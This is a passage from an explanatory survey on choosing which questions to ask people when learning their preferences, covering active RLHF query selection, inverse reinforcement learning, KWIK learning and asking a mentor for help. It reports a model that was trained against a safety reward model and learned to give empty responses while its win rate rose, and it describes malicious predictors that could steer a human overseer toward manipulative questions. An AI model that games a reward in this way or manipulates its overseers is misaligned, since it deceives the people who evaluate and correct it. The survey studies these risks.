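|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any two | 2 | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| UltraFeedback | Best of four random responses, and one of the others | 4 | 3.6 | 28.7 |
| MaxMin | Best and worst of all 30 | 30 | 11.1 | 31.8 |
| DeltaQwen | Responses from a large and a small Qwen model | 0 | 13.7 | 10.0 |
| InfoMax | Most uncertain comparison | 2 | 1.6 | 29.7 |
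| Double Thompson sampling | Two responses that might be the best | 2 | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| MaxMinLCB | A reliably strong response and its toughest rival | 2 | 1.6 | 23.0 |
| Double reversed Thompson sampling | One that might be the best, one that might be the worst | 2 | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | Largest plausible gap | 2 | 12.0 | 33.9 |

Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 0.8 points for the language model and 2 points for the reward model as noise. By that standard, InfoMax was clearly worse than random selection for fine-tuning and no better for the reward model. The two new rules, at the bottom of the table, produced well over twice the fine-tuning gain of random selection with the same number of judgments.

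The difference between DeltaUCB and random selection varied widely by benchmark. On AlpacaEval 2, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's responses, DeltaUCB gained 28.1 points, compared with 7.7 for random selection. On a maths benchmark, DeltaUCB gained 4.0 points and random selection gained 2.4. Random selection did slightly better on instruction following, gaining 2.8 points compared with 2.5 for DeltaUCB.

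Rules that favour uncertainty do badly here because a labelled pair both provides information about what the judge prefers and serves as training data for DPO. If one response is excellent and the other is nonsense, the label is predictable, but the contrast gives a strong training signal. The reward model might be much less certain which of two good responses is better, yet that pair can still be a weak training example. Melikidze and colleagues found that double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB did identify strong responses, but then paired them with other strong ones.

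DeltaQwen takes this furthest by always treating a response from a 32-billion-parameter model as better than one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model, without consulting the judge. It produced the best result for fine-tuning and by far the worst reward model. Much of the saving in fine-tuning therefore seems to come from the contrast within each pair, and less from learning the judge's preferences efficiently. DeltaUCB's 6-point lead over random selection on the reward-model test is better evidence that choosing questions helps a learner learn those preferences.

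Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues had seemingly different results in the earlier *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024), where double Thompson sampling worked best and they reported high performance with far fewer queries. Their agent chose queries while fitting its own reward model and left the language model unchanged. Melikidze and colleagues instead trained new models on the finished dataset, so a rule for choosing queries could work well for fitting the agent's reward model but still produce a poor dataset for training new models.

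*ActiveUltraFeedback* found a larger saving in labels for fine-tuning than for reward modeling. Models fine-tuned on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by the two new selection rules beat models fine-tuned on 60,000 randomly selected pairs, so one-sixth of the labels was enough. The reward model needed about 40,000 pairs to match one trained on a full dataset collected without active selection, a saving of only a third.

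These savings are in labels, and the method takes a lot of computation. Getting 10,000 comparisons means generating 300,000 responses. Random selection also did much better under IPO and SimPO, two alternatives to DPO, though only with large datasets.

### Skipping questions with predictable answers

The learner can also save labels by skipping some queries. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (Ji, He and Gu, 2024) first presents a theoretical algorithm that asks for a label only when its uncertainty about a comparison exceeds a threshold. If the reward is linear in d known features and the best response beats every worse one by at least Δ, the number of queries grows as d²/Δ², however many prompts arrive. The practical version, ADPO, works with DPO and has no such guarantee.

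For each pair, ADPO calculates the difference between the two DPO rewards. If the difference is below 1.5, meaning the model gives the more likely winner less than an 82% chance, ADPO sends the pair for labeling. If the difference is larger, it uses the model's prediction as the label. The agnostic method of Dasgupta, Hsu and Monteleoni also supplies labels itself, but it first compares rival hypotheses, while ADPO relies on one model's confidence, which could be misplaced. Like other rules based only on predictability, ADPO may also keep sending near-ties for labeling.

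Ji and colleagues tested ADPO on a 7-billion-parameter model with a dataset of about 62,000 labelled pairs. They averaged the scores on six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness.

| Training | Labels used | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0 | 57.29 |
| DPO, partway through the data | 35,700 | 58.60 |
| DPO, all the data | 62,000 | 58.66 |
| ADPO | 32,000 | 59.01 |
| ADPO without the model's own labels | 38,000 to 43,000 | 58.44 to 58.50 |

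ADPO reportedly does at least as well as DPO with about half the labels. But ordinary DPO was already within 0.06 points of its final score after 35,700 labels, so half the dataset would have been nearly enough even without active selection.

The last row isolates the effect of choosing questions. When ADPO ignored the confident cases instead of labelling them itself, it scored slightly lower than DPO did with fewer labels. The gain therefore came from training on the model's own predictions. The gain was also concentrated in TruthfulQA, where ADPO scored 3.6 points higher than DPO. Across the other five benchmarks, ADPO averaged 0.3 points lower.

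With a lower limit, ADPO used only 16,000 labels. This was too few, and the model's score on a maths benchmark fell from 27.9 before training to 20.4.

### When random selection did as well

Christiano and colleagues got mixed results in 2017 when they chose queries by ensemble disagreement. More recently, *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared active and random selection for language models trained with online DPO. Both versions used fresh responses from the current model, so they differed only in which comparisons went to the judge.

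Oh and colleagues tested an active rule that first picks the prompts on which the model's responses are least predictable, then picks the pairs of responses with the largest difference in DPO reward. They used four models with between 1.7 billion and 7 billion parameters, and covered harmlessness, helpfulness and general instruction following. The judges ranged from a small, weak reward model called DeBERTa to three versions of GPT-5. They ran each combination three times.

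Random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations of task, model and judge. It was ahead in all six combinations that used the GPT-5 judges, by 3 to 19 points. Many of the other differences were small compared with the variation between runs.

Active selection sometimes prevented large losses in accuracy. When Gemma 2B was trained for harmlessness under two of the weaker judges, random selection lowered its average accuracy on general benchmarks by about 10 and 12 points, with huge variation between runs, while active selection left it almost unchanged. Oh and colleagues suggest that the selection rule may make fragile training more stable. But on the instruction-following task with the DeBERTa judge, Llama's accuracy fell by 9 points on average with active selection and rose by 1 point with random selection.

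Active selection also took 20 times as long, at 181 seconds per round of asking and training instead of 9. This is a serious drawback when the judge is a program that answers almost instantly, but it matters less when the judges are people. If someone needs a minute to compare two responses, saving three comparisons per round would make up for the delay.

Oh and colleagues attribute the result to the quality of the pool. A modern language model already has extensive knowledge, and its own responses are varied and relevant enough that a random pair is a good question. This is plausible, but they tested one rule, on small models, and they acknowledge both limits. Their rule also selects pairs with a large reward difference, which Ji and colleagues skip because the model can already predict the answer.

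That makes it a poor test of the DeepMind method, which chooses pairs that an ensemble disagrees on. Asghari and colleagues also found that online training without a separate reward model, the approach Oh and colleagues use, improved somewhat on offline RLHF but was not competitive with their own online algorithm.

The result is harder to reconcile with *ActiveUltraFeedback*, where looking for large gaps worked well. One possible reason is that thirty models of very different sizes will often produce both an excellent answer and a terrible one, while several drafts from one small model may all be about equally good. The two studies also estimate the gap differently. Oh and colleagues use the language model being trained, while Melikidze and colleagues use an ensemble fitted to the labels.

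### What simulated answers show about people

None of the experiments in this section put their chosen questions to people. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) suggests why researchers often don't. Live feedback needs a suitable interface, answers arrive late, and their reliability varies. Even the labels that Ji and colleagues call human preferences probably came from a model, because they belong to the dataset used to train Zephyr, a model that Melikidze and colleagues list among the successes of synthetic preference data.

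A simulated judge allows a fair comparison between algorithms, because each is tested against the same preferences. The DeepMind judge is much larger than the model being trained and was trained on real human choices, so its preferences are far more complicated than a weighted sum of a few features. Asghari and colleagues argue that this complexity makes their results more likely to carry over to people.

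But their judge's answers follow the same choice model that the learner assumes, as they did in Ellis and colleagues' simulations. The judge in *ActiveUltraFeedback* is even more consistent because it always prefers the response with the higher score, even when the scores are almost equal. Each judge also represents a single set of preferences, while a real dataset usually combines answers from many people who disagree. We can't tell from these experiments whether an ensemble would learn from those disagreements that a pair is close to even or keep selecting that pair for labeling.

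When the same judge supplies both the labels and the final score, the learner also gets credit for learning the judge's mistakes. In an extreme case, Oh and colleagues trained Gemma 2B with Beaver, a reward model meant to measure safety. The model's responses averaged 206 characters at the start. After 500 steps, all 16 sampled responses were empty, yet the win rate had risen above 70%. A method that learns a judge's preferences with a tenth of the labels may also learn that judge's mistakes sooner.

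The DeepMind result is therefore good evidence that an algorithm can learn one complicated and stable set of preferences with far fewer labels than offline RLHF needs. It is weaker evidence that a developer paying human annotators would save as much. To find out, the developer could give the online and information-directed versions the same number of human labels, then have other people compare the two finished models' responses.

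## Questions that passive data leaves open at any size

In most of the comparisons so far, the passive learner would have caught up with the active one eventually. But if two hypotheses make the same prediction about every case it sees, it can't tell them apart, however much data it collects.

Suppose that on the traveller's usual routes, every connecting flight lands after midnight and every direct flight lands by early evening. She always books the direct flight. She might dislike layovers, or she might dislike arriving late. By Bayes' rule, each booking changes the odds between these two hypotheses as follows:

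new odds = old odds × P(booking | dislikes layovers) / P(booking | dislikes late arrivals)

An agent may be unsure whether a traveler cares more about flying direct or landing early. If both hypotheses give each of her bookings the same probability, the likelihood ratio is always 1, and even ten thousand bookings leave the odds unchanged. The agent could settle the matter by asking whether she would rather take a connecting flight that lands at 6 p.m. or a direct one that lands at 1 a.m.

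Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if enough data of the available kind would determine it. The reason for the traveler's choices is identifiable from questions but not from her bookings. Not knowing the reason does no harm until an airline starts selling a connection that lands at 6 p.m., because predicting whether she would book it depends on that reason.

Asking has this advantage in the strict sense only if the informative case never appears in the passive data. If one booking in 100 broke the pattern, the passive agent would wait about 100 bookings for its first useful case, and asking would only be a faster way to learn the same thing.

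### Shape or colour

*Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task* (Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem using a classifier trained only on red squares and blue circles. Sorting by shape and sorting by colour both fit every training example, but they would classify a blue square differently.

They tested whether a model could find examples like the blue square without any hint about what was ambiguous. They took a model already trained on a large general collection, trained it further on a few labelled examples, and then labelled the items in a pool that it was least confident about. They retrained it with the new labels and repeated the process. For comparison, they ran the same procedure with items chosen at random.

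In the Waterbirds dataset, a model classifies birds as landbirds or waterbirds. In the training data, 95% of the birds appear on a matching background of land or water, so a model that uses only the background does well. In the test data, only half of the birds appear on a matching background. In another dataset, Treeperson, a model classifies photos by whether they contain a person. In the training data, 90% of the photos with people also contain a building, and 90% of those without people contain a tree.

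| Dataset | What differs in the test data | Accuracy gain over random requests | Reduction in labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Backgrounds | 11 points | 5 times |
| iWildCam | Locations of wildlife cameras | 9 points | 1.8 times |
| Treeperson | Trees and buildings | 2 points | 1.6 times |
| Amazon reviews | Reviewers | 1 point | 1.3 times |

The gain was 25 points on the Waterbirds images where bird and background didn't match. These images made up a far larger share of the model's selections than of the pool. When Tamkin and colleagues raised the share of matching backgrounds from 50% to 95%, making the task more ambiguous, the advantage over random selection grew.

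Models trained from scratch gained nothing from choosing their own examples, and some did worse. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that pretraining gives a model separate features for things like bird type and background, so that its uncertainty rises when the two conflict. Pretraining on everyday photos didn't help with tumour tissue or satellite images, where active selection did no better than random selection and sometimes worse.

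These results are from 2022 and used models that are small by today's standards, and the fivefold saving is the largest of the four. Choosing which labels to request also only saved time, because random requests would turn up a mismatched bird about once in every 20 images. If the pool had contained only matching birds, no selection rule could have helped. Tamkin and colleagues point out that a model can't request a label for an example that isn't in the pool. It would have to create the missing example, such as the blue square, itself.

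### Many rewards for one behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced, is meant to infer what someone values from how they act. Ng and Russell also noticed that infinitely many reward functions can explain the same behaviour, even if the learner knows exactly what the person would do in every state of the environment.

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of someone moving around a grid who always takes a shortest path to square x. She might value only x, or she might also get a smaller reward from square y and pass through it when it lies on a shortest path to x. The learner can find out by building walls. If she goes to y when it is at most 4 steps away and x is at least 11 steps away, then y must be worth something to her, and the learner also gets an idea of how much.

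Some of the ambiguity is permanent, but most of this permanent ambiguity is harmless. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, changes no choice in any environment. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 therefore lead to the same behaviour as 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1. A person who is indifferent to everything could behave in any way, so the learner can never rule out indifference and has to assume the person isn't indifferent. Amin and Singh call these permanent ambiguities representational unidentifiability. They call the remaining ambiguity experimental, because two rewards that lead to the same behaviour in one environment would lead to different behaviour in another.

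They prove that a learner can remove the experimental kind if it can choose what every action leads to:

1. Offer the person a choice between pairs of states, keep the one she prefers from each pair, and repeat until only the best state remains.
2. Find the worst state in the same way.
3. For each other state, offer her a choice between staying there and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and the best with probability 1 − α.
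4. Use binary search to find the α at which she is indifferent.

If she is indifferent at α = 0.3, the state's reward is 70% of the way from worst to best. With d states and a precision of ε, the whole procedure takes on the order of log(d/ε) environments. For 1,000 states and a precision of 1%, it takes about 27 environments.

This number is small partly because each environment provides hundreds of tests at once. The learner sees what the person would do in every state, not just those on her route. If she revealed one choice at a time, the same procedure would take about 9,000 choices.

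Amin and Singh consider this much control unrealistic, so they also study a learner that picks from a fixed set of environments. At each step, it chooses the environment guaranteed to rule out the largest volume of candidate rewards. Because additional environments bring diminishing returns, this greedy rule needs only about n·ln(V/ε) environments to come within ε of what the best plan could guarantee with n, where V is the initial volume.

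Their experiment used a 10-by-10 grid in which the learner could only place walls. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1, and the rest had none. They tried many pairings of a single maze with a setting for the fitting method. Even the best pairing got the reward of some square wrong by more than 5 on average.

*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) studies how to use several tasks to predict what a person would want in a new one. It points out that cooperation between the human and the machine doesn't remove the ambiguity if they share only one environment. Some of her preferences make no difference there, so her actions can't reveal them even if she tries to be informative.

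All this assumes that the person acts optimally. If she sometimes takes a wrong turn, a single detour does not prove that she values y.

### Errors on average and errors at the wrong moment

An open question matters only if something important depends on it. When something does, the standard guarantees in learning theory differ in how well they protect the learner.

If training cases are random draws and the hypothesis class isn't too rich, a hypothesis that does well on those cases will also do well on average on new draws from the same source. An agent could use this guarantee to show that it gets 99.9% of bookings right on the traveller's usual routes. The guarantee doesn't cover a route that was never in the data.

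Online learning drops the assumption about the source. Cases can arrive in any order, even one chosen by an adversary, and the learner finds out the right answer after each. For suitable classes, the learner makes at most about k√T more mistakes in T cases than the best hypothesis does, for some constant k. With k = 1, that is at most about 100 extra mistakes in 10,000 bookings. There is no guarantee about when these mistakes occur, so one could affect an important booking, such as the flight to the traveller's own wedding.

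An agent that looks for cases where its hypotheses disagree can ask about them before the wedding. If it resolves every disagreement that could affect that booking, it gets the booking right the first time, which neither of the other guarantees ensures.

One serious objection is that the hypotheses may be hard to split, for example when each candidate differs from a base rule in a single case. This is almost unavoidable in a very broad class. For any computer program, there is another that behaves identically except on one input, so the class of all programs contains a huge number of these near-duplicates. An agent could give more weight to short programs, which tend to have fewer arbitrary exceptions, but it isn't clear that this is enough.

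The class may also leave out the true hypothesis. Suppose the agent considers only whether the traveller wants the cheapest flight or the fastest one, and she actually wants the one with the lowest emissions. One question would leave the agent with a single wrong hypothesis and no disagreements to ask about. A broader class is more likely to include what she wants, but it is usually harder to split.

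### One answer a day

In *Active learning for opaque, powerful predictors*, published on Arbital, Paul Christiano poses a problem that shows how much depends on being able to see the hypotheses. A system uses a predictor to answer 100,000 questions a day as a particular person would. She has time to answer only one herself. A day is bad if any of the predictions is unacceptable, and the aim is to have as few bad days as possible.

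Christiano measures errors by log loss. A predictor that gave probability p to the person's actual answer loses log₂(1/p) bits, so it loses 1 bit if p was one half. He assumes that some good predictor exists, and that the system's predictor loses at most R = 10 bits more in total than the good one, whichever questions the person answers. A day is good if the system's predictor has an expected loss over that day's questions less than 1 bit above the good predictor's.

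With random questions, the number of bad days can reach a million. On a bad day, the predictor is at least 1 bit worse over all 100,000 questions, so a random question exposes an average of at least 1/100,000 of a bit. Since the total can't exceed 10 bits, there are at most

N × R = 100,000 × 10 = 1,000,000

bad days on average, or more than 2,700 years of them.

An explicit set of hypotheses reduces this to about 1,000. In a simplified case without noise, there are 1,024 hypotheses, one of which is good. If they all agree on a day's questions, the day is good. If not, the person answers a question on which they disagree, which eliminates at least one hypothesis, so there can be at most 1,023 bad days. Christiano says that standard techniques give a similar limit when at least a thousandth of the weight is on good hypotheses.

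He doubts any method can guarantee much less. If each of the 1,024 hypotheses makes one odd prediction of its own, the system faces the airport problem again.

A large neural network gives predictions without a list of hypotheses behind them. Christiano considered having the predictor look for questions that it would answer badly. But even a good predictor would do badly on some questions, such as which of two identical flights a person will choose. The system would need to measure how far its predictor falls short of a good one, and it has no way to do that. Christiano knew of no method that avoids this problem in the worst case, and thought it might be impossible to solve without further assumptions.

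The ensembles in the language-model experiments are a partial substitute, since their members can disagree. They don't provide Christiano's guarantee, because networks trained on the same data may all have the same blind spot.

He is more interested in a harder version, in which a person answers a large question by delegating smaller ones. To estimate how many 100-bit primes there are, she might ask the system how many start with 10 and how many start with 11, with each question split further in the same way. This tree contains about 2.5 × 10³⁰ possible questions. One bad prediction deep in the tree can spread to the top if the predictor predicts the mistake and accounts for it in the answers above. Random checks would almost never find the original mistake.

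### When a bad predictor picks the question

Even with explicit predictors, choosing questions on which they disagree gives each predictor some control over what the person has to answer. Jessica Taylor's *A scheme for safely handling a mixture of good and bad predictors* considers a case where one of n predictors is good and the others may be malicious. A malicious predictor could agree with the good one on everything except a strange question that harms the person when she reads it, such as a text designed to manipulate her. The search for disagreement would find that question and show it to her.

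Taylor's remedy is to ask only about questions that come up anyway:

1. Take the questions in the order in which they arrive.
2. If the predictors with good records disagree significantly about one, ask the person, use her answer, and update every predictor's score.
3. Otherwise, use the prediction they agree on.

A malicious predictor can still wait for a particular question, but a question that would have come up naturally is unlikely to be dangerous. Taylor hoped to prove that the number of questions asked of the person would be not much more than proportional to n.

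The system may now have to interrupt her at a bad moment. Taylor suggests it could look ahead for disagreements about questions it expects soon, as long as the search is weak. It shouldn't examine the predictors' internals or go through a huge number of possibilities, because either could lead it to a question a predictor had planted.

Strange questions are a problem even when nobody is malicious, as Baum and Lang found with their made-up handwriting. Arbital's *Reliable prediction* mentions the similar precaution of drawing questions from a realistic model of the ones people ask.

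Under Taylor's rule, the learner can no longer invent informative questions. The booking agent wouldn't ask about a 6 p.m. connection before one existed. The answer starts to matter when the first one appears, and the agent would ask then, before booking.

### Answering only when the answer is certain

Li, Littman and Walsh had already given learners of this kind a formal standard in *Knows What It Knows* (2008). The paper opens with an agent that repeatedly crosses a small network and tries to find the cheapest route. The cost of each link is a weighted sum of three known features, but the agent doesn't know the weights. It tries the middle route, which costs 13, and finds that weights of 1, 1 and 1 fit everything it saw. These weights imply a cost of 14 for each of the other two routes, so the agent keeps taking the middle one. Every trip confirms its estimate, and it never discovers that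 the top route costs 12.

The agent can't correct its mistake using the data its own choices have produced. A more careful agent would check which costs it can infer from the ones it has seen. It could work out that the bottom route is worse, because that route's features are combinations of ones whose costs it already knows. It couldn't infer the cost of one feature on the top route, so it would try that route on its second trip and find that it is the best.

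For each case, a KWIK ("knows what it knows") learner must either give an answer within ε of the truth or say "I don't know", after which it sees the answer. The chance that it ever gives a wrong answer must be at most δ. The number of "I don't know"s must stay below a fixed limit, however many cases arrive. An adversary may choose the cases, but the truth must belong to the hypothesis class.

The selective sampling rule of Cohn and his colleagues meets this standard when the class is finite and the answers are noise-free. The learner says "I don't know" whenever the rule calls for a question, which can happen at most |H| − 1 times.

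Li and colleagues illustrate this with a bar. One of its regulars starts a fight whenever he is there, unless another regular, the peacemaker, is there too. The owner wants to predict the fights. With 20 regulars, there are over a million possible groups but only 380 possible pairs of troublemaker and peacemaker, so the owner has to say "I don't know" at most 379 times.

The limit can be much larger than the number of questions in a binary search, because the learner doesn't choose the cases. If the surcharges come up as $1,023, $1,022, $1,021 and so on, and the traveller refuses each one, every answer eliminates only one of the 1,024 thresholds. A few mistakes would make a great difference:

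| Mistakes allowed | Most times the learner has to say "I don't know" |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,023 |
| 1 | 61 |
| 10 | 0 |

If the learner is allowed ten mistakes, it can always answer with the majority, since every mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining hypotheses. If it is allowed only one, it can limit its questions to cases where either answer would eliminate at least 32 hypotheses, which can happen at most 31 times. Otherwise, it answers with the majority. If that answer is wrong, at most 31 hypotheses remain, and it needs at most 30 more questions.

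For some classes, a learner that must never be wrong has to ask far more questions. Suppose the traveller accepts a flight only if it meets all her requirements, which are some unknown subset of n conditions. A learner that guesses "no" whenever it is unsure makes at most n + 1 mistakes. Li and colleagues note that a KWIK learner may have to say "I don't know" on the order of 2^(n/2) times. With 40 conditions, the first learner makes at most 41 mistakes, while the KWIK learner may have to ask about a million questions.

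Noise also increases the number of answers needed. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 740 answers are enough to learn a single probability to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. For a weighted sum of d features, noise raises the limit from d answers to roughly d³/ε⁴.

*Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) describes KWIK as an extreme case in which a wrong answer carries an infinite penalty and abstaining carries a finite one. The paper makes both penalties finite, so it doesn't need to assume that the true rule is in the class the learner considers. But it guarantees only that the learner will do nearly as well as the best rule in that class, which may still make mistakes.

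Christiano's difficulty applies to language models because they have no list of remaining hypotheses to check for agreement. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) instead estimates how well a model knows the answer to each training question, then uses those estimates to train the model to say "I don't know". It reports that this method leads to better decisions about when to abstain than rival methods do, with only a modest loss of correct answers. The method offers no guarantee, so the model can still be confidently wrong.

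### Imitation without restarts

KWIK's elimination rule needs consistent answers, because a person who answers the same question differently on different days would soon contradict every deterministic hypothesis. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) allows for inconsistency by having the agent imitate a demonstrator whose choices may be random. It also allows every action to have lasting effects, whereas earlier guarantees for imitation assumed that the world resets after each attempt.

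Their imitator keeps a probability for each model of the demonstrator and ranks the models from most to least probable. It considers a model only if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of that model and those ranked above it. The imitator takes each action with the lowest probability that any of these models gives it. With the remaining probability, it asks the demonstrator to choose.

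Suppose two models remain. One gives a 70% chance that the demonstrator would book the direct flight and a 30% chance that she would book the connection, and the other gives 50% for each. The imitator books the direct flight 50% of the time, books the connection 30% of the time, and asks her the remaining 20% of the time.

If the true model is among those the imitator treats as plausible, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator would. When it asks her to choose, she acts as she normally would. So if it asks with probability θ, an action's total probability is at most 1 + θ times what it would be if she always chose, and an action she would never take still has probability zero. In the example, if the first model is true, the probability of the connection rises from 30% to 36%.

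Cohen and colleagues prove that the true model, with initial probability w, always stays among the serious ones with probability at least 1 − α/w. They also prove that asking becomes rare. With |A| available actions, the cubes of the asking probabilities add up to no more than

|A| · (24/w + 12) / α³

on average, however long the imitator runs. Events that are very unlikely under the demonstrator also remain unlikely under the imitator.

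These bounds are very loose. With two actions, w = 1/1,000 and α = 1/100,000, there is a 99% probability that the true model never leaves the set. The limit on the sum is about 5 × 10¹⁹, which allows the imitator to ask at every step for longer than anyone will run it. With the same numbers, the bound on unlikely events gives no useful limit, even for a single step, unless the demonstrator's chance of causing the event is below about e^(−3,600,000).

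Their simulation went much better. An imitator chose the features of restaurants for three fussy clients of a travel agency, starting with about half a million models of the human agent. Clients would quit if the recommendations clearly didn't match their tastes. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the imitator asked for help an average of 487 times per run, and no client quit. No client needed a restaurant in about five eighths of the steps, so the imitator asked for help in roughly 4% of the steps that required a decision.

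The demonstrator did belong to the class in that simulation. Cohen and colleagues name this assumption as a main weakness, since no computer model of a real person is exactly right. The programmers also have to set α well below w, which means estimating the probability they would have given the true model before seeing any data.

### Mistakes that nobody can undo

Standard online learning can tolerate a 1% chance of catastrophe at each step if the rate eventually falls. But 100 steps at that rate leave only a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) therefore multiply the chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step to get an overall chance. An agent's regret is a mentor's overall chance minus the agent's. They want both this regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks the mentor for help to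 approach zero over time.

They first prove that this is impossible in general, even if similar situations call for similar caution. Suppose there are 10,000 types of situation, each with its own safe action, and learning the answer for one type doesn't help with the others. Each wrong action adds, on average, a risk of catastrophe of just 1 in 40,000. If the agent faces a million random situations and asks about 1,000 of the types, it has to guess for the other 9,000 and gets about half of them wrong. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is then about 1 in 77,000, although the mentor would certainly have avoided it.

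The result changes if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn online. A finite Littlestone dimension is enough, because it limits how many times an adversary can surprise the learner. A finite VC dimension is also enough if the situations contain some randomness, which keeps an adversary from aiming at one exact case. Thresholds that can be any amount of money need this randomness because they have infinite Littlestone dimension.

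They also assume what they call local generalisation. If μ(x, a) is the chance of avoiding catastrophe when the agent takes action a in situation x, and π(x) is the mentor's action there, then

|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

for some constant L. In other words, what the mentor did in a similar situation is nearly as safe as what she would do in this one.

The algorithm gives each candidate policy a weight and reduces it when the policy's choice differs from the mentor's. At each step, there is a small chance that it queries the mentor as a check. Otherwise, it picks a policy at random according to the weights. If the mentor has never chosen the proposed action in a similar enough situation, the algorithm queries her before acting. The weights keep mistakes rare, and the similarity test limits the harm from each mistake.

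Both the regret and the rate of asking approach zero, but their speed depends heavily on n, the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. After T steps, the share of steps with a question falls roughly as T^(−1/(4n+2)) and the regret as T^(−1/(2n+1)). The table shows these terms for a million steps, without constants and logarithmic factors.

| Dimensions, n | Share of steps with a question | Regret |
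|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% |
| 2 | 25% | 6% |
| 10 | 72% | 52% |

With ten dimensions, an agent would need about 10⁴² steps before it asked questions only 10% of the time. In a complicated world, an agent would ask for help most of the time for as long as anyone could run it.

The agent also never sees how risky its actions were, so it can learn about danger only through the mentor. If she makes dangerous choices, it will learn to make them too. Plaut and colleagues think that a high-stakes system should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid applications without such a mentor.

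In their model, Plaut and colleagues judge the agent on the situations it meets, even if its own actions led it there. An agent that books a one-way flight to the wrong city may then choose as well as the mentor would from that city, but this doesn't make up for having gone. They leave open whether an agent can learn to act almost optimally, while asking the mentor less and less often, when some actions are irreversible and it gets only one attempt.

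## What limits the value of a person's answers

Most of the calculations so far assume that the traveller's preferences exist before the agent asks about them, and that her answers differ from them only by random noise. More answers always help under these assumptions, but if either is wrong, the agent may learn nothing from more answers or become more certain of something false.

### Answers that depend on the question

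Psychologists call a preference "constructed" when a person forms it while answering instead of recalling it. The classic sign is a preference reversal. Many people who choose a likely small prize over an unlikely large one still put a higher price on the large one. Choosing and pricing should reveal the same preference, but here they produce opposite rankings.

A commenter on Stuart Armstrong's 2018 post *Reward function learning* lists three things that happen when an AI asks a person what she wants. The AI learns about her preferences, she learns about them too, and she forms new ones. The commenter argues that nobody can cleanly separate these effects, and that people need to form new preferences because their existing ones are so contradictory and incomplete.

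Suppose the traveller would pay up to $440 extra to avoid a layover, but would want $520 off the fare to accept one. If the agent asks only about paying extra, it can use 100 well-chosen questions to estimate her threshold at $440, with a standard error of $10. It can't tell from her answers that asking about a discount would have given $520.

The agent can find out by using each wording for half of its questions. The standard error is then about $14 for each threshold and $20 for the difference between them, so a gap of $80 is easy to detect. Varying the order of the options tests for order effects in the same way.

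This measures the problem without removing it. If the airline's website presents the direct flight as a surcharge, $440 is probably the better guide to what she'll choose there. If neither wording is more natural, the agent has a range instead of a single threshold. That may be good enough, since only 8% of surcharges between $0 and $1,024 fall inside the range.

### Fatigue and refusal

In 2008, Pinar Donmez and Jaime Carbonell proposed proactive learning, a version of active learning in which the people answering questions may make mistakes, be busy or decline to answer. It drops the standard assumptions that there is only one source of answers and that this source is always right, always replies, and charges nothing or the same amount for every question. It chooses the question and the person to ask together, to get the most benefit from a fixed budget.

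Refusals can change which question is best. Asking about a surcharge at the traveller's threshold gives the most information if she answers, but it's also the hardest question for her to answer. Suppose she skips 70% of questions there and only 10% of questions $100 away, where an answer gives 42% as much information. A question at the threshold then yields 0.30 of a full answer's information on average, and the easier one yields 0.38. The agent should ask the easier one, unless it can also learn from skips, since a skip is evidence that the price is close to her threshold.

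Fatigue makes a person's answers less informative. If the range over which she wavers doubles from s = $50 to s = $100 as she tires, each answer at her threshold carries a quarter as much information. Fifty answers she gives when tired carry about as much information as twelve she gives when fresh. An agent that still assumes s = $50 will give all fifty the same weight as fresh answers.

A designer can also make questions less tiring by changing their format. *Adaptive querying for reward learning from human feedback* (2026) describes a robot that chooses both the situation to ask about and the kind of answer to request. The robot groups similar situations and asks more often about the groups where its predictions have been wrong. It then picks a format based on how much it expects to learn, how much effort the format takes, and how likely the person is to respond.

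The researchers tested this with 30 people and a robot arm that carried a soft toy and a rigid box past fragile objects. People could approve an action, choose the safer of two actions, correct the arm by moving it, or demonstrate a safe action. The penalty in the table counts collisions, with more points for serious ones.

| How the robot asked | Average penalty | Workload, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|
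| Chose both situation and format | 3.83 | 2.34 |
| Earlier method that also chose the format | 5.00 | 2.64 |
| Chose the situation, always asked for demonstrations | 10.50 | 2.56 |
| Chose the format, picked situations at random | 11.55 | 2.26 |

Choosing the format helped little if the robot asked about the wrong situations. The advantage over demonstrations alone is large, but the experiment doesn't show that mixed formats would beat the best single format. The lead over the earlier method is about the size of the new method's standard error, so it could easily be due to chance.

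The evidence on effort is weaker. People rated approving actions as significantly less work than demonstrating them (2.11 versus 2.62). But in the comparison of the four methods, the only significant difference in workload was between the earlier method and the one with random situations. *Adaptive querying for reward learning from human feedback* also treats the chance of a response as constant over time, so its method wouldn't detect fatigue.

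### Choosing whom to ask

Developers who train a reward model usually collect answers from many people and treat them as if they came from one person. *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) cites three well-known RLHF projects that did this despite finding disagreement rates of 23% to 37% among annotators and researchers.

A simple way to represent such differences is to give each person, or teacher, a rationality parameter β, which multiplies the difference in utility between the two options in the Bradley-Terry model. At β = 0 the teacher answers at random, and at a very high β she almost always picks the better option. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, by Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, shows that the teacher with the highest β is often not the best one to ask.

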